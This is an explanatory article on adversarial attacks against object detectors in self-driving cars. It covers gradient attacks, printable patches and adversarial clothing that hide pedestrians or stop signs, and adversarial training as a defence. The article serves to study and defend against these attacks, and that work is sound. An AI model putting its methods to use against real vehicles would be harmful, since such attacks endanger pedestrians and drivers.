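# Adversarial learning for self-driving cars: training an object detector against a generator that attacks it

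## Object detection on the road and how it can be fooled

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns boxes around the objects in it, each with a class and a confidence score. Self-driving cars use detectors to find other vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and signs in their camera images. But a sticker on a sign, or a pixel change too faint for a person to notice, can make a detector miss an object, give it the wrong class or report an object that is not there.

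One defence trains the detector against a second neural network, the generator, which outputs changes to an image that should fool the detector. These changes can be faint noise over the whole frame or a visible patch in one part of it. The detector trains on the changed images together with the correct answers, then the generator trains against the improved detector, and the two keep alternating. Only the detector goes into the car. Engineers hope that it will withstand attacks that were not in its training and stay accurate on ordinary images, but neither is certain.

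### From image to boxes

An object detector takes in a camera frame as a grid of numbers, scores many candidate boxes on it, and discards nearly all of them. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual outputs for each candidate: four numbers for the position and size of the box, a probability for each class, and in many models an objectness score, which rates whether the box contains an object of any class.

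Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well one box fits another. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For example, if two boxes are each 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so their IoU is 0.67. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

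*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) presented the original YOLO detector, in which a box's confidence represents the probability that it contains an object times its IoU with that object's true box. The detector multiplies this confidence by the probability of each class and drops every box whose score falls below a threshold. For example, if a box around a pedestrian has a confidence of 0.6 and a pedestrian probability of 0.9, its score is 0.54, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 keeps it. If an attack lowers the confidence to 0.5, the score falls to 0.45 and the detector drops the box, even though "pedestrian" still ranks far above every other class. An attacker can therefore hide an object just by lowering its score below the threshold.

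Several surviving boxes usually sit on the same object, and most detectors remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS). For each class, NMS keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a chosen IoU, and repeats with the remaining boxes. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would delete the lower-scoring of the two shifted boxes above. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) uses a cut-off of 0.7 for its candidate regions, which would keep both boxes.

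### One stage, two stages, transformers

YOLO is a one-stage detector, which means it predicts boxes and classes together in a single pass through the network. The 2015 version divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all. It runs at 45 frames per second, a speed that suits driving, and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists autonomous driving among the main uses of the YOLO family.

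Faster R-CNN works in two stages. The first scores preset boxes, called anchors, on how likely they are to contain an object of any kind. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has roughly 20,000 anchors, and NMS cuts the resulting proposals to about 2,000. The second stage classifies the highest-scoring proposals and adjusts their edges. Ren and colleagues' larger model ran at 5 frames per second on the hardware of the time. An object that the first stage scores too low never reaches the second, so an attacker can target either stage.

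Transformer detectors do not use anchors or NMS. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first, DETR. It uses a fixed set of learned vectors, called object queries, each of which returns either one box or the answer "no object". During training, a matching algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one query, so duplicate boxes count as errors and the network learns to avoid them. DETR equalled Faster R-CNN on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. It did better on large objects but worse on small ones, which is a drawback for driving because distant pedestrians appear small. Later models improved on DETR, and *DINO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reported 63.3 average precision on COCO's test images, the best result at that time.

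These families have since become more similar. YOLOv10 (2024) and YOLO26 (2026) both run without NMS, according to the version comparison in *YOLO26* (2026). *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) lists several transformer detectors that are now fast enough for real-time use, including LW-DETR and RF-DETR. Much of the research on attacks predates these changes and usually targets YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

### Scoring the detector and scoring the attack

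The standard accuracy score is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A box counts as right if it has the correct class and its IoU with the true box passes a set level. With a lower confidence threshold, the detector finds more objects but also reports more false ones. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class as the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean over all classes.

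The score depends heavily on the IoU level. The shifted box with an IoU of 0.67 is correct at a level of 0.5 and wrong at 0.75. Some papers report mAP at 0.5 only, while the COCO convention averages over levels from 0.5 to 0.95. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, ran YOLOv5 on 999 vehicle-related COCO images and obtained an mAP of 0.486 at 0.5 and 0.289 by the COCO convention. They then added Perlin noise, an artificial texture that a formula produces without the information about the detector that a tailored attack could use. The two scores fell to 0.278 and 0.164, a loss of about 43% in each.

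Many papers report an attack success rate, the share of attacked images or objects on which the attack achieves its aim, but each paper defines that aim for itself. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, describe a mislabelling attack that succeeds when the victim object carries the attacker's chosen label in a box with an IoU above 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues cite a vanishing attack that succeeds on an image only if every box in it disappears. A rate of 60% under the second rule may well reflect a stronger attack than 90% under the first, so success rates from different papers cannot be ranked against each other.

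### How an attacker computes the change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the way networks add up their inputs. Suppose a unit takes a weighted sum of n input values, and an attacker shifts each value by a tiny amount ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. The sum then rises by ε times n times the average size of the weights, so the total change grows with the size of the image even though each shift stays tiny. A colour image of 448 by 448 pixels, the input size of the original YOLO, has about 600,000 values to shift.

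Written out, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here x is the image, y the correct boxes and classes, θ the detector's weights and δ the perturbation. The loss L measures how wrong the detector's output is. The condition under "max" limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε. Ordinary training adjusts θ to make L small, while the attacker keeps θ fixed and chooses δ to make L large. A detector's loss is the sum of separate errors in class, position and objectness, which an attacker can also target individually.

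The quickest approximate solution is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. FGSM moves every pixel once, by the full ε, in that direction. With ε at a quarter of the full brightness range, people can still read handwritten digits easily, but one network misclassified 89.4% of the test digits. To get a particular wrong answer, an attacker computes the gradient of the loss for that false label and moves each pixel in the opposite direction, to lower that loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed for speed and that several smaller steps give better results than one large one.

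Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes those smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Each round recomputes the gradient at the current image, moves by a small step α, and then applies Π, which clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. It is hard to prove how close this comes to the worst possible perturbation. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) investigated this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations with nearly the same loss, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. Their networks classified digits and thumbnail-sized photographs, and the conjecture may not hold for a detector, which is a more complicated target because it has thousands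 of candidate boxes.

On a road, an attacker can rarely touch every pixel of the camera's image, but can put up a poster. An adversarial patch confines the change to one region and drops the limit on its strength:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

The mask m equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, p is the patch, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the formula replaces the pixels under the mask with those of p. The attacker then runs the same kind of gradient search on p alone. For a universal patch, which is meant to work on many images, the search maximises the average loss over all of them. Nguyen and colleagues describe two common additions for printed patches: averaging over random changes of lighting and viewing angle, and penalising colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

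Either kind of attack can have any of four results:

- A real object vanishes from the output.
- The object keeps its box but gets the wrong class. An early attack of this kind, ShapeShifter, produced stop signs that detectors took for something else.
- The box ends up in the wrong place. ShiftAttack does this through NMS: it raises the scores of badly fitting boxes until they displace the good ones.
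- The detector reports an object that does not exist.

An attack called PhantomSponges can also slow a detector down by creating so many false boxes that NMS takes longer, which is serious for a system that has to keep up with traffic. Detectors without NMS avoid this slowdown.

### What the attacker knows

Computing a gradient requires the detector's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has these weights, along with the architecture and the training procedure. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most submit images and read the output. Black-box attackers usually build the attack on a substitute model and rely on transfer, the success of an attack made on one model against another. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, though definitions vary. Winter and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has the architecture but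 neither the weights nor the training data. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study whose attacker may not know the architecture, and another whose attacker knows the structure of the defence but not its parameters. A defence tested only against black-box attacks can do much worse against white-box ones. The hardened photograph classifier of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy against black-box attacks but only 46% against their strongest white-box attacks.

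### Training against attacks

Adversarial training puts attacked inputs, with their correct labels, into the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues gave half the weight in the loss to clean digits and half to FGSM versions, which they recomputed continually as the network changed. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or higher, so the benefit came from aiming the noise at the network's weak points. Mądry and colleagues put the whole procedure into one expression:

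$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner "max" is the attacker's problem from above, with S as the set of allowed changes. Training is the outer "min", which finds the weights that make the average loss under the worst allowed attack as small as possible. If that loss is small for every image, no attack in S succeeds on any of them. However, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximation of the worst attack and is only as good as that approximation. The guarantee also covers only the changes in S. A detector that resists faint noise over the whole frame may still fail in front of a bright sticker if S did not include stickers.

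PGD is one way to fill in the inner problem, and a generator is another. The idea of setting two networks against each other is best known from the generative adversarial network (GAN), a method for producing realistic images. A GAN's generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. They share one objective,

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

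which D tries to raise by telling real from fake and G tries to lower by producing better fakes. When a generator trains against an object detector, the detector takes over the discriminator's place with a different job: it has to find the cars and pedestrians in the image, whether or not the image is genuine. Some attack generators keep a discriminator as well, to make their output look natural. One of these, UEA, adds a GAN loss to an attack loss. Its practical advantage is speed. Nguyen and colleagues report measurements in which UEA needed at most 0.05 seconds per image, while several attacks that optimise each image separately took from one minute to more than ten. Adversarial training calls for a fresh attack on every image in every round, and at ten minutes an image it would never finish.

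## The detector's loss terms as targets for attack and for training

A detector's loss adds up separate errors in class, position and objectness, so an attacker can raise whichever is easiest, or several at once, whereas an attack on a classifier can only change the image's one label. Anyone who trains a detector on attacks therefore has to decide which errors those attacks should raise. Between 2019 and 2022, three research groups each made a different choice, and later tests only partly support those choices.

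### Three errors in one sum

Winter and colleagues write the loss of a modern detector as L = L_cls + L_loc + L_obj. The first term is the classification loss:

$$L_{cls} = -\sum_{i \in O} \sum_{c=1}^{C} y_i^{(c)} \log \hat p_i^{(c)}$$

O is the set of candidate boxes that belong to real objects, C is the number of classes, and p̂ is the predicted probability of each class. The label y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, so each box adds the negative log of its true class's predicted probability to the loss. Raising this loss lowers that probability until another class has a higher one or the box's score falls below the detector's threshold.

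The localisation loss compares the predicted box b̂ with the true box b:

$$L_{loc} = \sum_{i \in O} \; \sum_{j \in \{x,y,w,h\}} \mathrm{SmoothL1}\big(\hat b_i^{(j)} - b_i^{(j)}\big)$$

The four values of j are the two coordinates of the centre, the width and the height. SmoothL1 grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones. Raising the localisation loss shifts the box off the object or gives it the wrong size.

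The objectness loss covers all N candidate boxes, including those over empty road:

$$L_{obj} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, y_i^{obj} \log \hat o_i + (1-y_i^{obj}) \log(1-\hat o_i) \,\big]$$

Here ô is the predicted objectness, and y^obj is 1 if the box contains an object and 0 if it does not. Raising this loss lowers the predicted objectness of a box that contains an object, so the detector can miss the object, and raises it for a box on empty road, so the detector can report something that is not there.

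Some detectors have no separate objectness term. SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector), a one-stage model common in this research, treats "background" as one more class. YOLOv8 also builds objectness into classification (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Can't Slow me Down*). An attack on the classification loss can also make objects vanish or appear in these models.

### How a stop sign disappears

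Suppose a YOLO detector gives a stop sign an objectness of 0.9 and a class score of 0.9. Its confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, far above a threshold of 0.3. An attack then lowers only the objectness, to 0.3. The confidence falls to 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the detector drops the box. The objectness loss for this box rises from 0.11 to 1.20, while the classification and localisation losses stay the same. A detector trained only against attacks that raise those other two losses would have had no direct training against this attack.

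Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, turned this weakness into an attack on YOLOv3. They changed the image until the detector's output came close to a false answer they had chosen. To hide every object, they used an empty scene as the false answer. This leaves nothing to add up in the classification and localisation sums, so the attack works through objectness alone. On PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 classes, it cut the detector's mAP from 83.43% to 0.31% in ten steps, changing no pixel by more than about 8 of the 255 brightness levels. A mislabelling version, which kept the objects but gave them false classes, made the detector label a stop sign as an umbrella. According to *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), the vanishing and fabrication attacks use the gradient of the objectness loss, and the mislabelling attack uses that of the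 classification loss.

Shifting the predicted box is a poor way to hide an object. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a trial of a patch that attacked only the IoU between the predicted and true boxes. The IoU fell to about 0.6, but the confidence stayed high and the object remained detectable, even when the patch only had to work on a single image. The final design lowers both. Attacking only the class confidence can also fail, according to *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), because the part of the network that places the boxes still works and later processing can recover the detection. The patch in that study attacks classification, box position and post-processing together.

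### Two losses that pull in different directions

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, made one of the first attempts to harden a detector against attack. They worked mainly with SSD, whose loss has one term for classification and one for localisation, and treated these as two tasks that share most of one network. An attack on either task damaged both because they depend on the same layers, so attacks that use only the classification loss can defeat the whole detector.

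But the gradients of the two losses differed in size and often in direction. Suppose that brightening a pixel slightly raises the classification loss by 3 units and lowers the localisation loss by 2. An attack on the sum will brighten the pixel, and in doing so it makes the box more accurate while it damages the class. Zhang and Wang concluded that such conflicts spoil the training attacks, and they kept the two tasks apart:

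$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\bar x \,\in\, S_{cls} \cup S_{loc}} L(\theta, \bar x, y)$$

S_cls contains the allowed images that maximise the classification loss, and S_loc those that maximise the localisation loss. In practice, each training round makes two attacked copies of an image, each with one step of FGSM, the attack described earlier. One copy raises the classification loss and the other the localisation loss. The detector then trains on whichever copy has the higher total loss.

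The undefended SSD scored 72.1 mAP on clean PASCAL VOC images. With changes of up to 8 brightness levels, the classification attack cut this to 1.5 and the localisation attack to 0.0. After training with the selection rule, the detector scored 29.1 and 31.9 under the same two attacks, compared with 18.3 and 27.2 after training on attacks against the total loss. The rule also helped against two published attacks not used in training, raising mAP from 0.3 to 28.5 under DAG and from 6.6 to 44.9 under RAP. However, mAP on clean images fell from 72.1 to 48.0, and small objects and classes that look alike remained difficult.

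The rule beat an attack on the total loss, which is a little odd. An attacker who targets the total loss directly can also choose any image in S_cls or S_loc, so a perfect search would find one at least as damaging. The rule's advantage therefore cannot come from a stronger worst case. It may arise because a single FGSM step is a crude search that conflicting gradients can easily misdirect. If so, a better search would shrink the advantage.

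*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) adopted the rule for a training scheme called Det-AdvProp, after finding that attacks on the total loss did about as well as attacks on classification alone, or worse.

### Keeping frequent classes from dominating

A street scene may contain twenty cars and one cyclist. If the attack maximises the average loss over all objects, it can do well by concentrating on the cars, and the detector then gets little practice at finding a cyclist under attack. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, changed the average:

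$$L_{class} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\big(l_{cls,j} + l_{loc,j}\big)$$

C is now the number of classes present in the image, and n_c is the number of candidate boxes that match objects of class c. If 90 boxes match cars and 10 match a cyclist, the cyclist gets a tenth of the weight in the ordinary average and half in the class-wise average.

Chen and colleagues also capped the classification loss and the localisation loss of each object at 6. Without a cap, the classification loss grows indefinitely as the probability of the true class approaches zero, so the attack could focus entirely on one object. A classification loss of 6 corresponds to a probability of about 0.25%. Lowering the probability further doesn't increase the capped loss, so the attack has to target other objects.

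A fast version of the training method uses each gradient calculation twice, once to improve the attack and once to update the detector. In this version, the class weighting affects only the attack, and the detector learns from its ordinary loss.

Class weighting helped on COCO but not on PASCAL VOC. On COCO, the SSD trained with class weights reached an mAP of 0.142 under a ten-step classification attack, compared with 0.100 for a version that treated all objects alike and 0.130 for Chen and colleagues' fast version of Zhang and Wang's method. On PASCAL VOC, the SSD scored 0.224 with class weights and 0.229 without them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the VOC photographs, most of which show few classes, so there is little to balance. Road scenes usually contain several classes in unequal numbers and should be closer to COCO in this respect, though the experiments included no driving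 dataset.

Although the classes had equal weight in the attack, the hardened detector was more robust for some than for others. Under the class-wise attack on VOC, its average precision was 0.435 for cars, 0.316 for people and 0.033 for cows. The version without class weights did almost as well for people, at 0.311.

### Objectness in driving scenes

Neither method targeted objectness separately. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Choi and Tian, 2022) added it as a target, using YOLOv4, whose loss has all three terms. YOLOv4's box-position term combines IoU, the distance between the box centres and the difference in shape, but it has the same role as the localisation loss above.

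Choi and Tian used two datasets, KITTI and COCO_traffic. KITTI contains street scenes filmed from a car. They split its 7,481 labelled images equally between training and validation, and used three classes (car, cyclist and pedestrian). For COCO_traffic, they selected eight classes from COCO that matter on the road, including traffic lights and stop signs, which gave 71,536 training and 3,028 test images. Without an attack, the detector scored 80.10 mAP on KITTI and 66.10 on COCO_traffic, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. All the attacks were white-box.

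The table gives the mAP points lost to ten-step PGD, the repeated form of FGSM, with ε in brightness levels out of 255.

| Dataset and ε | Attack on localisation | Attack on classification | Attack on total loss | Attack on objectness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, 2 | 1.22 | 0.87 | 42.44 | 42.64 |
| KITTI, 4 | 4.11 | 2.64 | 51.47 | 51.67 |
| KITTI, 8 | 10.66 | 9.59 | 55.48 | 55.83 |
| COCO_traffic, 2 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 36.55 | 37.55 |
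| COCO_traffic, 4 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 43.84 | 43.93 |
| COCO_traffic, 8 | 3.24 | 3.58 | 46.88 | 47.08 |

On KITTI, an objectness attack with a limit of 2 levels did about four times as much damage as either of the other single-term attacks with a limit of 8. Choi and Tian describe objectness attacks as 45.17% more effective on KITTI and 43.50% more effective on COCO_traffic, but these figures are differences in mAP points at ε = 8 and compare objectness only with classification and localisation. The lead over an attack on the total loss is 0.35 points on KITTI and 0.20 on COCO_traffic, so an attacker could have done nearly as much damage without knowing that objectness was the weak point. The gap was wider with a single FGSM step. At ε = 8 on KITTI, the objectness attack lowered mAP by 27.31 points and the total-loss attack lowered it by 22.04.

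In the example images, the objectness attack filled the scene with false detections. This fits the formula, because most candidate boxes contain no object and the attack can raise the loss through any of them. The stop sign example shows only part of this weakness, since a driving system would also have to cope with false detections of obstacles.

For the defence, Choi and Tian extended the selection rule from two candidates to three. In each round, they made one FGSM attack per loss term, with ε = 4, and kept the one with the highest total loss. They then trained the detector on the clean image and the attacked one together. They compared this with training on a single term, on the total loss and with the older two-candidate rule. The next table shows the mAP of each model under a ten-step objectness attack at ε = 4.

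| Attacks used in training | KITTI | COCO_traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.43 | 22.17 |
| Localisation | 37.86 | 33.23 |
| Classification | 39.29 | 31.71 |
| Stronger of these two (Zhang and Wang) | 36.13 | 33.26 |
| Total loss | 39.65 | 34.58 |
| Objectness | 49.43 | 33.30 |
| Strongest of the three terms | 42.26 | 34.77 |

At best, hardening raised accuracy by 21.00 points on KITTI and 12.60 on COCO_traffic, recovering about 41% and 29% of the accuracy lost to the attack. The detector remained 30.67 and 31.33 points below its original accuracy on clean images.

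The two gains also come from different methods. On KITTI, training on objectness attacks alone was best by a wide margin, and choosing among attacks on all three loss terms gave a worse result. On COCO_traffic, the three-way choice was best, but it beat training on the total loss by only 0.19 points. Choi and Tian suggest that classification and localisation conflict more on KITTI, so that training against attacks on one harms the other, while objectness overlaps with both. Their evidence for the overlap is suggestive at most, since it is a two-dimensional plot of attacks on one KITTI image. They do not report how the hardened models performed on clean images, so we don't know whether the 21-point gain came with lower accuracy there.

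### What later tests kept and changed

Wang and colleagues estimated the loss of accuracy on clean images by retraining newer YOLO models with the objectness method and with the two-way rule, then testing them on BDD, a large driving dataset. With objectness training, YOLOv5 fell from 50.7 to 33.8 mAP on clean images. Under Overload, a slowing attack of the same kind as PhantomSponges, its mAP rose from 4.7 to 25.8. The two-way rule gave similar results, with 34.0 mAP on clean images and 24.5 under attack. Losing about 17 points in ordinary driving is a large sacrifice for protection against an attack that may never happen.

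Their own method keeps the objectness loss as the training target because the detector's outputs under an objectness attack closely resembled its outputs under the slowing attack. The cosine similarity was 0.875 to 0.95 (1 would mean that the outputs point in the same direction), compared with 0.2 or less for classification attacks. They changed where the attack is applied, masking out real objects and putting the training perturbations mainly around them, because false boxes tend to appear in the background first. On PASCAL VOC this cut YOLOv5's drop in clean accuracy from 17.4 points to 4.4. On BDD the improvement was much smaller, from 33.8 to 34.6 mAP.

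*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) re-tested the 2019 and 2021 methods with a stronger attack, and both did worse than before. Earlier evaluations had used PGD with steps as large as the whole limit, while the re-test used 20 steps, each a quarter of the limit. At ε = 8 on PASCAL VOC, under a classification attack, an SSD trained with the two-way rule scored 19.6 mAP, one with class-aware training scored 21.0, and one trained only on the total loss scored 20.7. Under the other attacks, the three models were within a point of each other, so neither refinement had a clear advantage any longer.

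*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), a later defence, failed the same test. It kept the separate attacks on classification and localisation and added a component to distinguish attacked images from clean ones. The component recognised only large perturbations, so when Li and colleagues reduced the attack's step size, the reported mAP of 41.5 under classification attacks fell to 0.7.

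The backbone's initial weights mattered more than the choice of loss term. A detector's backbone, the part that extracts features from the image, usually starts with weights from training on clean photographs. Li and colleagues instead used a backbone already adversarially trained as a classifier, and they also adjusted the optimiser and learning rate. For Faster R-CNN trained with plain total-loss attacks, these changes raised mAP under the classification attack from 19.0 to 32.2 and clean accuracy from 58.5 to 69.7. The new backbone alone raised mAP under attack to 29.0, which was most of the gain.

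In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) still test detectors with separate attacks on the classification and localisation terms, along with attacks that hide, invent or mislabel objects. They warn that adversarial training usually depends on the attack objective and loss used, which may limit its value against new attacks. They instead limit how much the network's internal features and class scores can change when the input changes by a given amount, whichever loss the attacker chooses. Combining this limit with adversarial training raised mAP on attacks absent from training by up to 15 points, compared with an ordinary SSD given the same adversarial training. Winter and colleagues obtained their most robust detectors by training on a mix of attacks with different aims.

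## How a generator learns to produce attacks

FGSM and PGD compute the attack on each image from scratch. A generator is first trained on thousands of images against a detector whose weights stay fixed. It can then produce each attack in a single pass, without computing a gradient. This is far faster, but the attacks are often weaker, so several designs add a short search at the end to recover some of the lost strength.

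### One search per image or one training run

A per-image attack looks for the best perturbation δ for one image x. A generator G with weights φ solves one problem for all images together:

$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\, x+G_\phi(x),\, y)\big]$$

Training improves the generator by updating its weights φ, while the detector's weights θ stay fixed. The gradient of the loss passes back through the detector to the attacked image, and from there to φ. After training, the attacker can generate attacks without the detector.

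A generator cannot beat a perfect search under the same limits, because the search can pick the best δ for each image while the generator has to produce every δ with one set of weights. Real searches are imperfect, so the gap between them and a generator can be small.

In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018) compared the speed of a trained generator with that of a per-image attack. Their generator, Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), took 0.01 seconds per image. DAG, the per-image attack that Zhang and Wang used as a test, took 9.3 seconds because it often needs 150 to 200 gradient steps. Training UEA took six passes through 5,011 photographs, or about 30,000 image passes. DAG would use that many steps to attack 150 to 200 images, so by this rough count UEA saves computation when there are more images than that to attack.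 The saving lasts only as long as the detector stays the same.

Another option is to search for patches faster. *IPG* (Lee and Na, 2025) reports a method that produces patches up to 11.1 times as efficiently as existing methods, with comparable attack strength, and proposes it for adversarial training.

### From an image to a perturbation

UEA's generator takes a clean photograph and returns an attacked copy. It is an encoder-decoder network, which compresses the photograph into a compact set of features and builds a full-size image from them. A discriminator learns to tell the attacked copies from clean photographs. The generator's loss has four parts, with α, β and γ as weights:

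$$L = L_{GAN} + \alpha L_{2} + \beta L_{class} + \gamma L_{feature}$$

The GAN loss falls when the discriminator classifies an attacked image as clean, and L₂ is the distance between the attacked image and the clean original. Both terms keep the change faint, but they are penalties and don't strictly limit how much any pixel can change, unlike ε in PGD.

The class loss comes from DAG:

$$L_{class} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{n} \big[\, f_{l_n}(t_n) - f_{\hat l_n}(t_n) \,\big]$$

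Here t_n is a candidate region that the first stage of Faster R-CNN scores at 0.7 or higher, l_n is its true class, and l̂_n is a wrong class picked at random. The function f gives the detector's raw score for a class. A car region that scores 8 for "car" and 1 for "sheep" adds 7 to the loss. Training pushes this difference below zero, so that "sheep" scores higher than "car".

The feature loss attacks an earlier part of the detector:

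$$L_{feature} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{m} \big\| A_m \odot (X_m - R_m) \big\|_2$$

X_m holds the features that layer m of the backbone extracts from the attacked image, and R_m is a fixed random pattern of the same size. A_m gives more weight to places where many high-scoring candidate regions overlap, which is mostly where the objects are. As this loss falls, the features of a car become close to noise. This happens before the detector proposes boxes or classes, so the attack should also affect other detectors that share the backbone.

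On PASCAL VOC, UEA's generator and DAG both cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 0.70 to 0.05. On SSD300, which neither attack had used, DAG lowered mAP only from 0.68 to 0.64, while UEA lowered it to 0.20. Most of this advantage comes from the feature loss, because a version of UEA with only the class loss also barely lowered SSD300's mAP. Both detectors used the same backbone, VGG16, so the result may not hold for detectors with a different one.

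### From random noise to a patch

UEA changes the whole frame, which an attacker on the street can rarely do. A patch generator instead takes a list of random numbers z and returns a patch p, and a separate step pastes p into the training images. Other designs give the generator additional inputs, such as the gradient of the network under attack.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, trained a patch generator to hide people:

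$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(U_{conf}(p) + \alpha\, U_{TV}(p)\big)\Big] - I(p, z), \qquad p = G_\phi(z)$$

U_conf is the detector's average confidence in its boxes after the patch is pasted onto people in the photographs. U_TV penalises rough patterns. I(p, z) is the mutual information between the patch p and the random numbers z, which measures how much p reveals about z. Without this term, the generator could find one successful patch and return it for every z. A helper network estimates the mutual information by learning to tell matching pairs of p and z from mismatched ones.

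Hu and colleagues tested the patches on YOLOv2 and scored the detector against its own output on clean images, so its average precision without an attack was 1. A texture of random colours lowered this to 0.963, and random samples from the generator lowered it to 0.470. They then froze the generator and searched for the values of z that produced the most damaging pattern, which lowered the score to 0.362. An earlier patch, made by searching directly over pixels, reached 0.352. Random samples were clearly weaker than the pixel search, but searching over z closed nearly all of the gap.

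The generator did better than pixel search when the pattern had to cover clothing. A camera may capture any part of a shirt, so every part of the texture has to work. Tiling the earlier patch across the cloth and cropping random pieces weakened the attack, raising the score from 0.352 to 0.827. Direct searches for a texture that would stay effective when randomly cropped scored between 0.606 and 0.855, while the generator's textures scored 0.470 and 0.362 on random crops. The generator applies the same filters at every position, so whatever works in one part of the cloth works in the others.

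Hu and colleagues also had the texture printed on fabric and made into clothes. They measured success as the share of video frames in which YOLOv2 failed to box the wearer correctly, averaged over nine confidence thresholds. The rate was 89% for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt, compared with 9% for random colours. But the wearers stood two metres from the camera, and the effect weakened with distance. A car has to detect pedestrians from much further away.

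### Keeping the attack physically possible

A pattern that works in one digital image may fail after printing or from a different angle. The usual remedy is the averaging over random views mentioned earlier, known as expectation over transformation (EoT):

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\big[\log \Pr(y^* \mid R(x, p, t))\big]$$

R draws the patch p into the image x under a random transformation t, such as a new angle, size or brightness, and y* is the output the attacker wants. Suppose one patch lowers a detector's confidence in a pedestrian to 0.05 from straight ahead but leaves it at 0.9 from the side, while another lowers it to 0.4 from both directions. Their averages are 0.475 and 0.4, so a search that minimises average confidence selects the second patch. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the second patch hides the pedestrian from both directions, while the first works only from straight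 ahead.

*Dynamic Deception* (2026) uses EoT to search for an effective patch, and can start from a plain grey one. Each round pastes the patch into new training images under new transformations, and the detector gradually starts to report a stop sign where the patch is. The range of transformations depends on the intended use. *Vax-a-Net* (2020), whose generator also takes the class to imitate as an input, rotates its patches by up to 45 degrees and scales them to fill between 1% and 25% of the image. Printed clothes also need random warping to imitate the way cloth deforms, as *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes. An attack trained with EoT may not work in conditions the search never simulated, such as rain.

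Besides the penalty on unprintable colours, patches for printing usually include a smoothness term, according to Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*. This term is total variation, the U_TV above, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$U_{TV} = \sum_{i,j} |p_{i,j} - p_{i+1,j}| + |p_{i,j} - p_{i,j+1}|$$

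A row of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The second pattern is more likely to remain visible at a distance, where a camera blends neighbouring pixels.

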